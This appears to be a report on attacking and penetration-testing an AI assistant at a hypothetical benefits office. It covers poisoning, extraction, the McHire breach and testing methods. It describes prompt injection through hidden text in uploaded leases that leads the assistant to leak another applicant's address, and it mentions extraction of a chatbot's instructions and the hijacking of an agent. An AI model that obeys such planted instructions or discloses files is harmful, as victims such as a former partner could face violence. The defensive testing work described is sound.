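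Planted material can mislead even when it is accurate. *Factual Yet One-Sided* points out that most research on these attacks, and defences such as fact-checking, assume that the planted text contains a checkable error. Somebody with a grudge could add ten accurate notes about an applicant's missed appointments and leave out the hospital stay that explains them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes that planted material can also affect every later search until someone removes it.

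The office has more control over this form of poisoning than over any other. Keeping applicants' uploads in the same searchable store as the rules, or letting every member of staff edit both, makes an attack easier. To prevent one, the office can store the rules separately, require two people to approve a change, and show the caseworker who added each passage and when. It can detect tampering with the rules by comparing the store every night with an approved copy. Case notes change too often for this comparison to work, so the office would have to rely on the record of who wrote what.

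### Attacks that draw information out

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs and trains a copy on its outputs. This harms the provider directly, because someone else now has a version of its product. It can also harm applicants indirectly. A forger with a good copy of the office's forgery detector can use it to refine fake payslips until they pass, and the office may respond with stricter checks that delay honest applicants. An applicant who submits a few documents a year and sees only the final decision learns too little to build a copy. The risk would grow if the office offered a public website that scored documents instantly.

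In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set by looking for signs that the model was trained on it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov, Cooper et al., 2025) applied one of the strongest known methods to language models of up to 1 billion parameters. The method requires the attacker to train more models for comparison, which is expensive. It worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen record from the training set above a randomly chosen record outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

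How much a correct guess reveals about a person depends on the training data. Learning that a web page was in a general training set reveals little about its author. But if a provider trained a model only on people whom the office had investigated for fraud, an employer or neighbour who learned that someone was in the training set would also learn of the investigation. Even when the average score is below 0.7, the attack may identify a person with an unusual record more confidently than most.

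Attackers can sometimes extract a model's training text. The NCSC warns that a model may reveal content from its training data even after it has lost access to the original files. If the provider fine-tuned the assistant on complete case files, someone questioning the model might obtain a passage from a doctor's letter about a former applicant. The office can't easily remove what a model has learned from a letter, even if it deletes the letter from its document store. The most effective protection is to keep real case files out of training. If the provider needs examples, the office can supply invented ones or remove names, addresses and unusual details from real ones, though someone who knows an applicant well may still recognise her from an edited file.

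An assistant's answers can also leak records without any poisoning or training, when it retrieves a current file that the reader shouldn't see. The attack described earlier, in which a man uses a lease to obtain his former partner's address, works this way. The same leak can happen by mistake. If two applicants are both called Maria Novak and the software matches files by name, one may receive a letter that mentions the other's illness. The woman who is ill learns of the leak only if the recipient or the office tells her. Matching files by case number and checking the reader's permission before the model sees the text prevents both kinds of leak.

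### McHire, and the weak password at the supplier

In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining McHire, a recruitment site used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees. The site's chatbot, Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. The researchers first tried prompt injection, according to their account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh). It failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies.

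The researchers then looked at the login page for restaurant owners, which directed owners to McDonald's own login system but had a separate link for Paradox.ai staff. They entered "123456" as both username and password, which let them into a test account. There they found that the software fetched an applicant's record by its number without checking whether the account was entitled to see it. Their own test application was numbered about 64,185,742, and when they entered a lower number, they received another applicant's details. This flaw, called an insecure direct object reference, is common in ordinary web software. The records contained names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, as well as a code that would let someone log in as the applicant.

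The researchers said that more than 64 million applicants were at risk. Paradox.ai replied in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records were chats with no link to a candidate and no personal information. Five of the seven records that the researchers downloaded did identify a candidate, but seven records are too few to settle the true number. The company also said that, according to its records, nobody else had accessed the test account, which had been idle since 2019. That covers only the test account, and the researchers say that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used the record-number flaw.

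The researchers could find no contact for reporting security problems and had to email staff at random, but the response was quick once the report reached the right people. They sent their report at 5:46 pm, and the password stopped working at 7:31 pm. Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both problems, and later announced a security contact and a scheme to reward people who report flaws. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said that it had ordered the supplier to fix the problem immediately and that it holds its suppliers to high standards of data protection.

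Audits and penetration tests had not prevented any of this. Krebs on Security (2025), a journalist's site about computer crime, reports that Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against two well-known security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. The company said it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. It also said none of its penetration tests had found the record-number flaw. Krebs on Security found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. Paradox.ai said few of the stolen passwords were still valid.

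For applicants, the main danger was fraud. A criminal who knows that someone has just applied to a particular restaurant can pose as its manager and ask for bank details "for payroll". Applicants could not have protected themselves, because they had to hand over the data to apply. The franchisee could do little more, because its supplier's staff logged in separately and the restaurant's own login rules did not cover them. A deployer should therefore ask for a list of every account that can reach its data, including test and contractor accounts, and require the same login protection for all of them.

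It should also limit how much data the supplier keeps. The benefits office receives 75,000 applications a year, so a supplier that keeps copies for six years would hold 450,000 files, and one that deletes them after six months would hold about 37,500. The office needs older files for appeals, but it can keep those itself.

The supplier may have its own suppliers. *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor* (da Costa) reports that in October 2026 intruders used stolen credentials to break into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other firms. They reached driving-licence data that Uber had stored there, and at least 7,870 people in three American states received notices. Fireworks AI believed that the intruders wanted to steal and sell access codes for AI models, so the drivers' data may not have been their target.

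Suppliers can also expose data without anyone breaking in. The Cybernews article *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes how 302.ai, which resells access to many language models, left its customers' files open to the public. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some from another company's customer-support bot, whose users probably did not know that 302.ai existed.

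### What an attacker would need at the benefits office

The table sets out the office's exposure to the attacks in this section.

| Asset | Attacker | Access needed | Who is harmed | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original training text | Someone who publishes documents online | Pages that the developer will collect | Applicants whose cases the backdoor affects | The model's developer |
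| The installed model | Someone who republishes an altered copy | An account on a model-sharing site | Any applicant | The provider, by replacing the copy |
| Rules and case notes | A dishonest employee, or a thief with a staff login | Permission to edit | Everyone to whom a false rule or note applies | The office |
| Past cases used for fine-tuning | Someone who questions the model | Repeated use of the assistant | Former applicants, and relatives or doctors named in their files | The office, by withholding the files; the provider, by retraining |
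| Current case files | An applicant, or an inquisitive employee | An upload or a staff login | Another applicant | The provider, by limiting searches; the office, by restricting staff access |
| The forgery detector | A forger | Many submissions with visible results | Honest applicants who face stricter checks | The provider |
| The supplier's copies of files and logs | A criminal | One working password at the supplier | Everyone whose data the supplier keeps | The supplier; the office can require deletion |

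The office should first secure the rulebook and the supplier's accounts. An attacker needs only a password to compromise either and can harm hundreds or thousands of people, and the remedies are cheap and well understood. Poisoned training text deserves much less of the budget, because an attacker would have to plant it long before the office chose a model and the office could do little about it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* makes a similar judgement for hospitals, describing hidden instructions in retrieved documents as often more pressing than data poisoning. The office would need to reconsider these priorities if it let the provider fine-tune the assistant on past decisions, because its staff could then poison the model and former applicants' files could leak from it.

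## What counts as a penetration test of an AI system

The benefits office could pay a security firm to find out which of these attacks would work against its assistant. But firms sell several kinds of assessment under overlapping names, and some would not show this. The office might buy a server scan believing it was a penetration test, or hire capable testers who break into the network but never test the assistant by uploading a payslip.

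### What a conventional test demands

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, SP 800-115 (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network.

Before the test, managers give the testers permission in a document, often called the rules of engagement, that lists the systems they may attack, the systems they must leave alone, and the methods they may use. The document also protects the testers, who will be doing things that the office normally forbids. Anyone else who owns part of the network usually has to consent in writing too. The benefits office therefore can't authorise an attack on its provider's servers by itself, and it probably also needs the consent of the firm that runs the language model.

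The testers then have to show that an attack works. They find a weakness, exploit it, use what they have gained to look for more, and continue until they know how far a real attacker could get. In most tests they look for combinations of weaknesses, because several minor ones can add up to a serious one. Suppose the city's website lists its caseworkers' names, the login page allows unlimited guesses, and every caseworker can edit every case note. A tester could use the names to guess a password and then alter a note in a stranger's file, which would show that an outsider can influence the decision on that person's rent.

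For each finding, the report should explain what an attacker could read, change or delete, and recommend a repair. The office later repeats the test to confirm that the repairs worked.

Weaknesses in a trained model are harder to repair. Programmers can often fix an ordinary flaw with a small change to the code, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied the small image changes that fool classifiers, and they have made little progress against them. Ordinary computing has a few similar cases, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in processor design. The industry deals with these by blocking known exploits where it can and adding other layers of defence.

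Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class and recording each way of exploiting it as a separate flaw. The benefits office would then record the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in documents as a lasting weakness, and the search tool that lets one applicant's lease expose another's address as a flaw the provider can fix. Repeating a test word for word could give a false pass, because a filter may block only that wording, so the testers should write new attacks of the same kind.

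### How it differs from other assessments

| Assessment | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software compares the office's machines with a list of known flaws | Outdated software, missing patches and wrong settings | Whether anyone could use a flaw to do harm, alone or combined with others |
| AI red teaming | People or programs try to make an AI misbehave | Kinds of misbehaviour, including ones nobody expected | Whether a realistic attacker could cause harm, unless the team also attacks the surrounding system |
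| Robustness benchmark | Testers score a model on a fixed set of hostile or distorted inputs | How models compare on the same inputs | How a model performs in the office's own setup or against new attacks |
| Bias audit | Auditors compare results for different groups of people | Whether, for example, the assistant recommends refusal more often for disabled applicants | Whether an attacker can change a decision |
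| Conformity assessment | The provider, or in some cases an independent body, checks a system against the AI Act's requirements | That the assessor found the legal requirements met | That the system will withstand a particular attack |
| Penetration test | Testers attack the system with permission | That a particular attack works, and what harm it does | That no other attack would work |

Scans are quick and worth running often, but they produce many false alarms and someone has to interpret the results. The risk levels they assign can also be wrong for a particular organisation. In an example from Scarfone and colleagues, a scanner marks a file server as a moderate risk because it would send passwords unencrypted, but the server is open to the public and uses no passwords.

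AI red teaming is harder to distinguish from penetration testing because people use the term in different ways. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it from military war games through cybersecurity to AI, and argues that its meaning has narrowed. Red teams originally also challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas many AI companies test only what they have already built. A red team in the older sense might have asked whether the benefits office's assistant needed to be able to send letters.

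In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, people at firms that test other companies' AI described red teaming as simulating attackers to find technical risks. A risk management expert described it as testing in advance to keep the AI from producing harmful content. A supplier who used the term in the expert's sense might give the office a long report on whether the assistant will insult applicants that doesn't cover whether it will disclose their files. The office should ask for a description of the work rather than rely on the term.

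Some red teams work much like penetration testers. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes imitating real attacks on complete products rather than only scoring the model. This approach may not be typical. Sinha and colleagues draw on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component, and the AI teams did not report scanning for ordinary security flaws or exploiting them. An AI team of that kind could have passed McHire because its chatbot resisted prompt injection, and missed the weak password that exposed applicants' records.

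Some researchers think AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own testers, reporting centres and rewards for people who report flaws. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the AI or the software around it. They add that a system can be insecure even if each of its parts is secure, and that proper controls can make a system secure even if its parts are not. For a deployer this reply seems right, because an applicant whose file leaks is harmed equally whichever route the attacker took. Separate AI teams make more sense for a model's developer, who has to consider misuse in thousands of products.

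*Reality Check* (2025) notes that red teaming, unlike a static benchmark, can simulate real use. In NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, a penetration tester describes a chatbot that was never supposed to reveal its internal instructions. The team had run an automated set of known attacks and thought its coverage was good. Two days after launch, a user obtained the instructions by varying a known trick in a way the set did not cover. Trying such variations is much of what an organisation pays a penetration tester to do.

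### Penetration through the system's behaviour

A conventional penetration tester usually succeeds by gaining access to something. An applicant who hides an instruction in a lease gains no access, but an AI assistant may still send him his former partner's address. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose a wider definition, in which an attacker penetrates an AI system if he can feasibly cause AI-governed behaviour that violates an operational objective, under an explicit threat model.

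The definition covers only systems in which a trained model materially influences the results. The benefits assistant qualifies because it recommends decisions and sends letters, but a system that used a model only to sort last year's files for a statistical report would not.

**The behaviour must be AI-governed.** AI-governed behaviour includes what the model writes or predicts, and the searches, letters and human decisions that its output shapes. In the lease attack, it runs from the search for the woman's file to the letter that contains her address. Testers have to follow it to the end, because the model may write down the address without anybody receiving it if the letter tool only fills in a fixed template.

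**The threat model must be explicit, and the attack must be feasible within it.** For example, the threat model might describe an applicant who can upload documents but has no staff login. This applicant can plant text in a lease he uploads, but he can't edit the assistant's standing instructions. A test that edits those instructions therefore doesn't show what he could do, though it would be fair if the threat model described a dishonest employee of the provider.

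**The attacker must cause the behaviour.** Allahbakhsh and colleagues have testers run the system first without the hostile text and then with it. If the assistant posts the address even when the lease contains no hidden instruction, the office has a serious fault, but the attack did not cause it.

**The behaviour must violate an objective.** The office has to state the objective before the test, precisely enough for a tester to recognise a failure. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague. An objective can be an absolute rule, like the two that the office has set, or a threshold, such as a minimum share of correct recommendations under attack. The violation can be indirect, as when a misleading summary causes a caseworker to make the wrong decision.

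For a finding to count, testers must demonstrate all of this and record the conditions, including the model version, the documents retrieved, and the number of attempts and successes. The office cannot act on a finding as vague as "the model was fooled".

The paper is a conceptual preprint from July 2026. It proposes a six-step procedure and illustrates it with the hypothetical assistant that sorts security alerts. Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no trials and no results from a real system. It is therefore not yet known whether two teams of testers would classify the same finding the same way, or whether a test built on this definition would find more than a good conventional test that also included hostile documents.

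### The five possible outcomes

The paper distinguishes five results that a test can have. The examples here come from the benefits office.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Testers show that an attacker can feasibly cause behaviour that violates an objective | A hidden instruction in a lease makes the assistant post another applicant's address |
| Conditional penetration | The same, but only with certain settings, permissions or circumstances | The lease works only if an administrator has allowed searches across all files |
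| Behavioural susceptibility | An attacker changes the system's behaviour without violating an objective | The assistant tries to open the other file, and the search tool refuses |
| Non-security model failure | The system makes a mistake, and testers establish no feasible way for an attacker to cause it | The assistant misreads a blurred payslip |
| No observed penetration | The attacks that testers tried did not work under the stated threat model | None of the hostile documents has any effect |

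Each outcome calls for a different response. The office has to deal with a confirmed penetration, but it may be able to remove a conditional one by changing a setting. A susceptibility may need monitoring, more testing or a cut in the assistant's powers. It is also worth recording, because the provider might later widen the search tool without knowing that the tool's refusal was the only thing protecting the other applicant. Model failures go to whoever is responsible for quality. The last outcome applies only to the attacks the testers tried and does not mean the system is secure.

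The line between confirmed and conditional penetration is unclear because every attack depends on some setting. The office should ask whether the condition holds in the live system. If searches across all files are switched on today, the woman's address is already exposed, and calling the penetration "conditional" understates the problem. A provider who wants to keep the contract has a reason to prefer the milder label.

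### Four hard cases

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which is called hallucination. Suppose the assistant invents a rule excluding students from housing support and recommends refusing a student, and a busy caseworker agrees. This is not a penetration, however much the student loses, because there is no attacker. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would class it as a model failure and probably leave it to whoever is responsible for model quality. But a small office may have a contract with testers and nobody in charge of quality, in which case the contract should require the testers to report these errors too. They should also check whether an attacker could cause the same error deliberately, for instance by adding a sentence to a case note.

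Suppose hidden text leads the assistant to recommend refusing an eligible applicant, but the caseworker notices and grants the claim. The applicant loses nothing, and the finding is a susceptibility. Caseworkers may not catch every such mistake, though. If the attack produced a wrong recommendation in 20 of 100 attempts and caseworkers noticed 18 of them, two eligible people would still be refused. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to examine human review as a security control that can fail like any other. The test should therefore include caseworkers with their usual workload, because a reviewer with only one file will notice more than she normally would.

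An attacker with a stolen administrator's password could switch off the control that blocks refusal letters without a caseworker's approval. The assistant would then send refusals that nobody had reviewed, which is a penetration under both the old and new definitions. But if he only copies the case database, no model is involved. The new definition requires AI-governed behaviour, so it doesn't strictly cover him, even though he has broken the privacy objective for every applicant. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call conventional penetration a special case of their definition and clearly mean to include him. The office can close the gap by having its contract count any attack that breaks an objective as a penetration, whether or not the AI is involved.

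An applicant who words a true claim to get a better result from the model is harder to classify. Suppose a charity advises people to write "at risk of losing my home" instead of "behind with the rent", because the assistant recommends granting claims with the first wording more often. An applicant follows the advice, and everything in her letter is true. She has influenced the assistant by a feasible route, but she has deceived nobody, and people have always chosen their words to suit officials. If the office treated her as an attacker, it might investigate or penalise an honest person. The fault is that the assistant treats people in the same circumstances differently, to the disadvantage of those who write badly or have no adviser, and a bias audit is a better way to look for that than a penetration test.

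If she had instead put the phrase in white text that only the model could read, she would have been hiding her influence from the caseworker, and the office could reasonably call that an attack. Her claim would still be genuine and the grant correct, so the finding would be a susceptibility, and the office would have no good reason to take the money away.

### Objections to the wider definition

If penetration no longer means getting in, the word may become too broad to be useful. A manager who hears that testers have penetrated the assistant may imagine a stolen database when in fact an odd payslip changed one recommendation. The definition excludes ordinary errors, but it includes behaviour that "materially contributes" to a failure, which could cover almost any attempt to influence a system that advises people. The conventional term was never very narrow, though. Scarfone and colleagues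 include testers who get into a building to steal equipment, or who phone the help desk posing as a colleague and ask for a new password. The office can avoid most of the confusion by requiring testers to state the attacker's route and the resulting harm next to the label in every finding.

A more serious objection is that whoever writes the objectives can decide the result. Confidentiality means much the same in every organisation, but each deployer writes its own operational objectives, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues concede that specifying them is partly a matter of values. A provider could propose objectives that its product already meets, while a tester who wants an impressive report could propose ones that no system would meet. Stating the objectives in advance stops people from changing them later, but it does not correct a weak objective.

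The benefits office already has this problem. The review objective was met in the shared lease attack even though the woman lost her grant, so a tester who applied the definition strictly would report only a susceptibility. The office could tighten the objective by counting a review only if the caseworker has seen who supplied the evidence. It could also show the draft objectives to a welfare advice organisation, whose clients lose out if the objectives are too weak.

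The remaining objection is that a conventional tester can often show that an attack works every time, whereas a hidden instruction might work in three attempts out of a hundred. Allahbakhsh and colleagues set no minimum success rate. They suggest weighing the rate against the severity of the harm, and call for research on how much evidence is enough. Some conventional attacks are uncertain too, such as those that depend on acting at exactly the right moment while a program holds special privileges. The difficulty is also smaller for an absolute rule. The privacy objective allows no leaks, so one demonstrated leak by a feasible route violates it, and the office needs the success rate only to judge how urgent the repair is.

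Chance matters more when a test finds nothing. If a hidden instruction works once in 200 attempts, a test of 100 attempts has about a 61% chance of missing it. Testers would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. These figures assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true, so they are only a guide. Even so, when testers report "no observed penetration", the office should ask how many attempts they made and how varied those attempts were.

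## How a penetration test of an AI system is carried out

Suppose the benefits office hires a security firm to attack its assistant for two weeks. The firm sends three people: one who knows web software and networks, one who knows language models, and a former caseworker who knows how the office decides claims. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend this kind of mix because a tester who understands only infrastructure may miss a hidden instruction, while someone who knows only models may miss an ordinary break-in. The testers work on a copy of the system that the office has filled with invented applicants, so their attacks don't affect real applicants.

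They follow the six steps that Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose:

1. State the objectives that the system must preserve.
2. Trace the behaviour that the model shapes, from the documents it reads to the letters and decisions that follow.
3. List the places where an attacker could influence that behaviour.
4. Decide what will count as a failure.
5. Run the attacks in realistic scenarios, many times.
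6. Report the evidence, from the attacker's first move to the harm.

The firm can take individual tests from the *OWASP AI Testing Guide* (Morana and Meucci, 2025), whose penetration tests start from a threat model. The guide has 32 tests, of which 14 concern the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. Several are directly relevant to the office's two objectives, such as those for indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, limits on what the assistant may do, and people's over-reliance on AI. The test for theft of a model during development is the provider's concern.

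OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, meaning it is at an early stage. A contract that requires "testing to the OWASP guide" would also not specify how deep the testing must go. The office could add a level from OWASP's *AISVS*, a standard for verifying the security of AI systems. Level 2 is meant for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, which fits the assistant.

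### Objectives, behaviour and the threat model

The office already has its two objectives, but the testers need to know exactly what would count as failing each one. They agree that the privacy objective fails if any letter or message contains personal data from a file its recipient has no right to see. For the review objective, they adopt the stricter reading, under which a review counts only if the caseworker has seen who supplied the evidence.

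The testers then follow one invented payslip through the system. The upload page stores it, a program extracts its text, and the model uses the search tool to find related notes, then writes a recommendation and a letter. At each stage the testers note whether ordinary software could stop a failure or whether preventing it depends entirely on the model. Here the only safeguard against the assistant opening other people's files is its standing instructions, so the search tool is an obvious target.

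To build the threat model, the testers mark every point on that route where material arrives from someone the office doesn't control. For each point, they write down who could add material there, what else that person could reach, and what that person might want. The office and the provider then correct the list, since only they know, for example, whether a former employee's login still works.

| Attacker | Can reach | Cannot reach | Might want |
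|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | His own uploads | Staff accounts, standing instructions | A grant, or another person's address |
| Landlord in a dispute | The text of a lease that his tenant uploads in good faith | Everything else | The tenant's claim refused |
| Dishonest caseworker | Case notes and files | Standing instructions | A grant for a friend, or news of a neighbour |
| Criminal without an account | The public website and login page | Any file, at first | Thousands of records to sell |
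| Provider's employee | Standing instructions, tools and logs | The office's staff accounts | Data, or revenge |

The landlord would be easy to overlook as an attacker. His tenant is an honest applicant who unknowingly uploads the attack, so checking applicants' identities would not help.

The threat model also determines what the office has to authorise. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that, besides listing servers, the permission must cover actions such as planting text in documents, creating false cases and triggering the letter tool. If the contract omits these actions, a careful firm will test only the servers.

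### No, partial and full inside knowledge

A tester with no inside knowledge starts with the public website and a form, as any applicant would. She may spend several days working out that a language model reads the uploads and can send letters. This shows roughly how much a stranger could discover in that time, but a real attacker isn't limited to two weeks, so finding no vulnerabilities is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

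In a partial-knowledge test, the tester also has an applicant's login, a caseworker's login and a description of the tools. This setup is suited to simulating the dishonest caseworker in the threat model, and it saves days of guessing.

A tester with full knowledge of the system can read its standing instructions, the search tool's code and the logs. If an attack fails, she can see whether a filter blocked the document or the model ignored it, and adjust the next attempt. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute this kind of access when the institute looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The testers could use versions of the models with some guardrails removed, read the monitoring models' reasoning, and have some protections switched off to test others separately. A deployer usually can't offer as much, because the provider or the model's developer controls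 this access, so it should ask for access when it buys the system.

A tester can know how the system works without having extra power over it, for example by reading the standing instructions but attacking only by uploading a lease. This combination is probably the best value for the benefits office, since it finds weaknesses quickly without giving the tester powers that an applicant lacks. An applicant could learn the name of the search tool from a former employee, or the assistant might reveal it, and OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to assume that attackers know the attacks in the test set. If the provider objects that no applicant would know the name, the testers can settle the matter by repeating the attack without the inside information and reporting both success rates.

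For classifiers such as the office's forgery detector, OWASP describes a search in stages. If an attacker could obtain the model's parameters, the testers use them to look for small changes to an input that produce a wrong result. Otherwise they work from the model's outputs alone, and then try a substitute model. OWASP's example is a system that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester can't get the model, and searching with its outputs finds no attack that is both feasible and harmful. She then trains her own model on a database of horse photographs with known ages, finds altered pictures that fool it, and tries them on the real system. One of them would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

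The tester may spend days training a substitute model only because the threat model includes an expert attacker with that much time. The altered input must also be one that an attacker could deliver in practice. At the benefits office, the testers would have to print the altered payslip and photograph it with a phone, as an applicant would, because the camera may blur the changes away.

### Accounts, interfaces, access rights and cloud settings

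Conventional testing comes early because it is quick and its results affect the rest of the test. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of how UK government teams used AI models in cyber defence, describes a team that ran ordinary scanning tools first. An AI model then treated the results as leads, combined them into possible attack paths and checked whether each was viable. In another team's system, a person checked every line before escalating anything, and dealt with the false alarms. The benefits office should expect the same checks from its testers and refuse a report that contains only a scanner's output.

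The testers list every account that can reach applicants' data, including the provider's accounts and any left over from development. They check whether the login page limits password guesses and whether someone can log in with only a password. These checks could have found the "123456" password at McHire's supplier.

**Interfaces.** Programs send each other requests that website users never see. The testers alter these requests, for example by replacing one case number with another. They also call the letter tool directly to request a refusal letter that has no recorded approval. OWASP recommends testing tools this way, without the language model, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions will not hold against prompt injection. If the tool sends the letter, the system fails the review objective, even if the model would have refused the request.

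**Access rights.** The testers query the search index with the logins of two caseworkers who should see different files. OWASP considers a search that returns forbidden passages a failure even if the model does not use them, because the data has already left the place where it was protected. The testers also restrict a document and search for it again. If the office hides a woman's new address from general view but the index keeps an old copy, people without permission can still find the address.

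When the testers check the cloud settings, they look for storage that anyone can open, passwords saved in program code, and logs that contain complete medical letters. They also check that the assistant cannot alter its own logs, since the office will need them if something goes wrong.

The conventional and AI parts of the test overlap where an ordinary security flaw affects what the assistant reads or does. For example, an applicant might be able to log in and write to the folder that holds the rulebook. A conventional tester might report this as a misplaced permission of moderate importance, but a tester who knows that the assistant reads its rules from that folder would recognise that one applicant could change the decision on everyone's claim.

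The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI combined traditional software flaws with a hijack of the agent, which under certain conditions would let an attacker remotely control the user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

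### Failure criteria and scenarios

Before running any attacks, the testers agree on how to classify each possible result, so that no one is tempted to call any odd output a success. If a letter contains another applicant's address, the system has failed the privacy objective. If the assistant opens the other file but nothing from it leaves the system, they record a susceptibility in the model and, separately, a fault in the search tool's access control.

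Testers first run each scenario without hostile text, as a baseline. They can then tell whether the attack caused a failure and, as OWASP points out, distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

The testers begin with a collection of known attacks and rewrite them for the office. An attack that uses the letter tool to disclose an address matters much more here than a generic one that makes a chatbot swear, but to invent it, the testers need to know what the office does. They upload the documents through the real application page, because sending text straight to the model would skip the scanner and the filters. They also check that the hidden text reaches the model. If the text-extraction program drops white lettering, the model never receives the instruction, and the attack's failure is not evidence that the model can resist it.

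Software can check most of the results. Each invented applicant lives on a street that doesn't exist, so searching the outgoing letters for those street names shows whose address has leaked. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* describes the same method for detecting leaks of training data, using unique marker text that can be spotted in the model's output. Software is worse at judging whether a recommendation is subtly misleading, so the former caseworker reads a sample.

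If a filter catches a phrase, the testers reword it, translate it or spread it over two documents. Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. OWASP notes that testing tools often rely on published attacks, and warns that an attack that fails in a single message may succeed when spread over many. The benefits assistant doesn't hold conversations with applicants, but an applicant could split an attack between a document uploaded in March and another in April, because the assistant will read both.

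An assistant could pass all of these tests by rejecting anything suspicious, which would hurt honest applicants. A doctor may write "please disregard my previous letter", which looks much like a hidden instruction. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, measures both how often attacks succeed and how often the system complies with legitimate requests, because a defence that refuses every request to change a decision also blocks legitimate exceptions. The benefits office should have the testers submit honest documents that look suspicious as well. If the filter wrongly stopped 1% of applications, it would delay three people a day.

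### What the trial counts mean

Suppose the testers prepare eight leases, each with a differently worded instruction to find another applicant and put that applicant's address in the uploader's letter. They submit each lease 25 times, for 200 attempts in all, and six letters contain the address. The observed attack success rate is 3%.

Another 200 attempts would probably not produce exactly six successes, so the testers should also report a range. The Wilson interval is a common method for shares like this one:

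(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.03), n is the number of attempts (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. The interval is about 1.4% to 6.4%. If testers repeated the test many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 5.4% here. It fails when no attempt succeeds, because it then gives a range from zero to zero, however few attempts there were.

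Suppose instead that none of the 200 attempts had succeeded. If the true success rate were r, the chance of that would be (1 − r)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1.5%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is therefore about 1.5%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.1%.

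An attack that succeeds 1.5% of the time is still a risk if attackers can repeat it. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%.

However, real attempts are not independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can err in either direction. In the benefits office's test, five of the six successes came from one lease, which worked in 5 of its 25 runs, or 20%. An applicant who had that lease would have almost an even chance of success within three uploads, far more than the average of 3% implies. Conversely, if the 1.5% were an average over a few kinds of application where the attack nearly always works and many where it never does, most applicants could try 100 times without success. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can also improve the next, which the independent calculation leaves out.

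The 200 runs of eight leases are less informative than the Wilson interval suggests, because the formula treats the runs as independent. The testers should report results for each lease and use many different documents rather than repeatedly running a few. They should also rerun the successful lease before quoting the 20% figure, because they picked it for doing well and part of its success may have been luck.

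Testers need to repeat an attack because a language model can respond differently to the same document. Developers can reduce this variation by changing the model's settings, which NVISO notes helps with repeatable checks, although the model may still break its rules. When testers estimate how often an attack works, they should use the live settings, because those are the ones applicants face.

### A sample finding

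Here is how the testers might report the attack. The details are invented, but a real finding needs all of them.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Result | Confirmed penetration; the privacy objective failed |
| Threat model | An applicant with an ordinary online account and no staff login. He knows the name of his former partner, who also receives benefits |
| Scenario | He uploads a lease with hidden text. A caseworker opens the day's applications as usual. The assistant finds the woman's file and puts her address in his confirmation letter |
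| Version tested | Assistant release 4.2; language model of 3 March; standing instructions version 18; filters set as in live use; search tool open to all files |
| Baseline | 200 runs with the same leases but no hidden text: no search outside the applicant's file and no leak |
| Trials | 8 leases, 25 runs each. The assistant opened the woman's file in 31 of 200 runs and disclosed the address in 6 (3%; 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%). Five of the six came from one lease |
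| Person harmed | The former partner, who took no part and would not know. She could face violence or have to move again |
| Severity | Critical |
| Repair | At once, the office stops automatic letters. The provider then limits the search tool to files linked to the current claim, and the letter tool to a fixed template |
| Retest | No leak in 200 runs with eight new leases. The assistant tried to open the woman's file in 28 runs, and the search tool refused each time. It also refused every direct request for an unlinked file |
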